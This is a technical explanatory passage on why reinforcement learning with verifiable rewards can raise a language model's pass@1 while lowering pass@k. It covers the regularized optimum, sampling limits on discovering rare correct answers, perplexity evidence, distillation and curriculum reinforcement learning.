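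Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass rate over many attempts. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 61%, because the trained model usually fails all 256 attempts at the second problem.

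The exact regularized optimum could not produce this reversal. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others, π* raises the probability of a correct answer on every prompt where the base model can give both correct and incorrect answers, at every positive β. Its pass@k is therefore at least as high as the base model's for every k. At β = 0.1, it would solve the second problem 99.6% of the time. So when a base model overtakes a trained one, the trained policy is not the regularized optimum for correctness on the test problems. The cause may be noisy updates, limits on what the network can represent, or training on some problems that harms performance on others.

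When β is small, trained models fail to find rare answers because of limited sampling, not because of the density-ratio bound. At β = 0.01, the exact optimum would almost always return a correct answer even if its reference probability is one in a million, but a training algorithm has to sample that answer before it can reward it. If the algorithm draws 10,000 responses to the prompt while the answer is still this rare, it has only about a 1% chance of drawing it. Lowering β or removing the penalty does not change that chance.

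The same study reports that the reasoning of RLVR models already lies within the base model's sampling distribution. Part of the evidence is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Low perplexity under the base model shows that the tokens are fairly likely on average, but the whole text can still be much less likely under the base model than under the RLVR model. An average log-ratio of 0.05 per token adds up to 100 over 2,000 tokens, a factor of about 10⁴³. Pass@k avoids this problem by counting correct answers instead of particular texts, but k samples provide little information about answers much rarer than one in k.

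In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) track which verified solutions a model keeps, gains or loses during RLVR. They find that current practice can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves while it loses access to other correct solutions. In some models, token choices became more uncertain on average even though the final answers became less varied.

By contrast, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger teacher) introduced new reasoning patterns in the pass@k study and extended the range of problems the model could solve. This fits the sampling explanation, because the teacher supplies answers that the student would almost never have sampled itself.

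The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite for reinforcement learning with a curriculum, which usually orders problems from easy to hard. The theory allows this. If a method learned on easy problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand, 10,000 samples would contain about ten correct answers, enough for direct reinforcement to begin.
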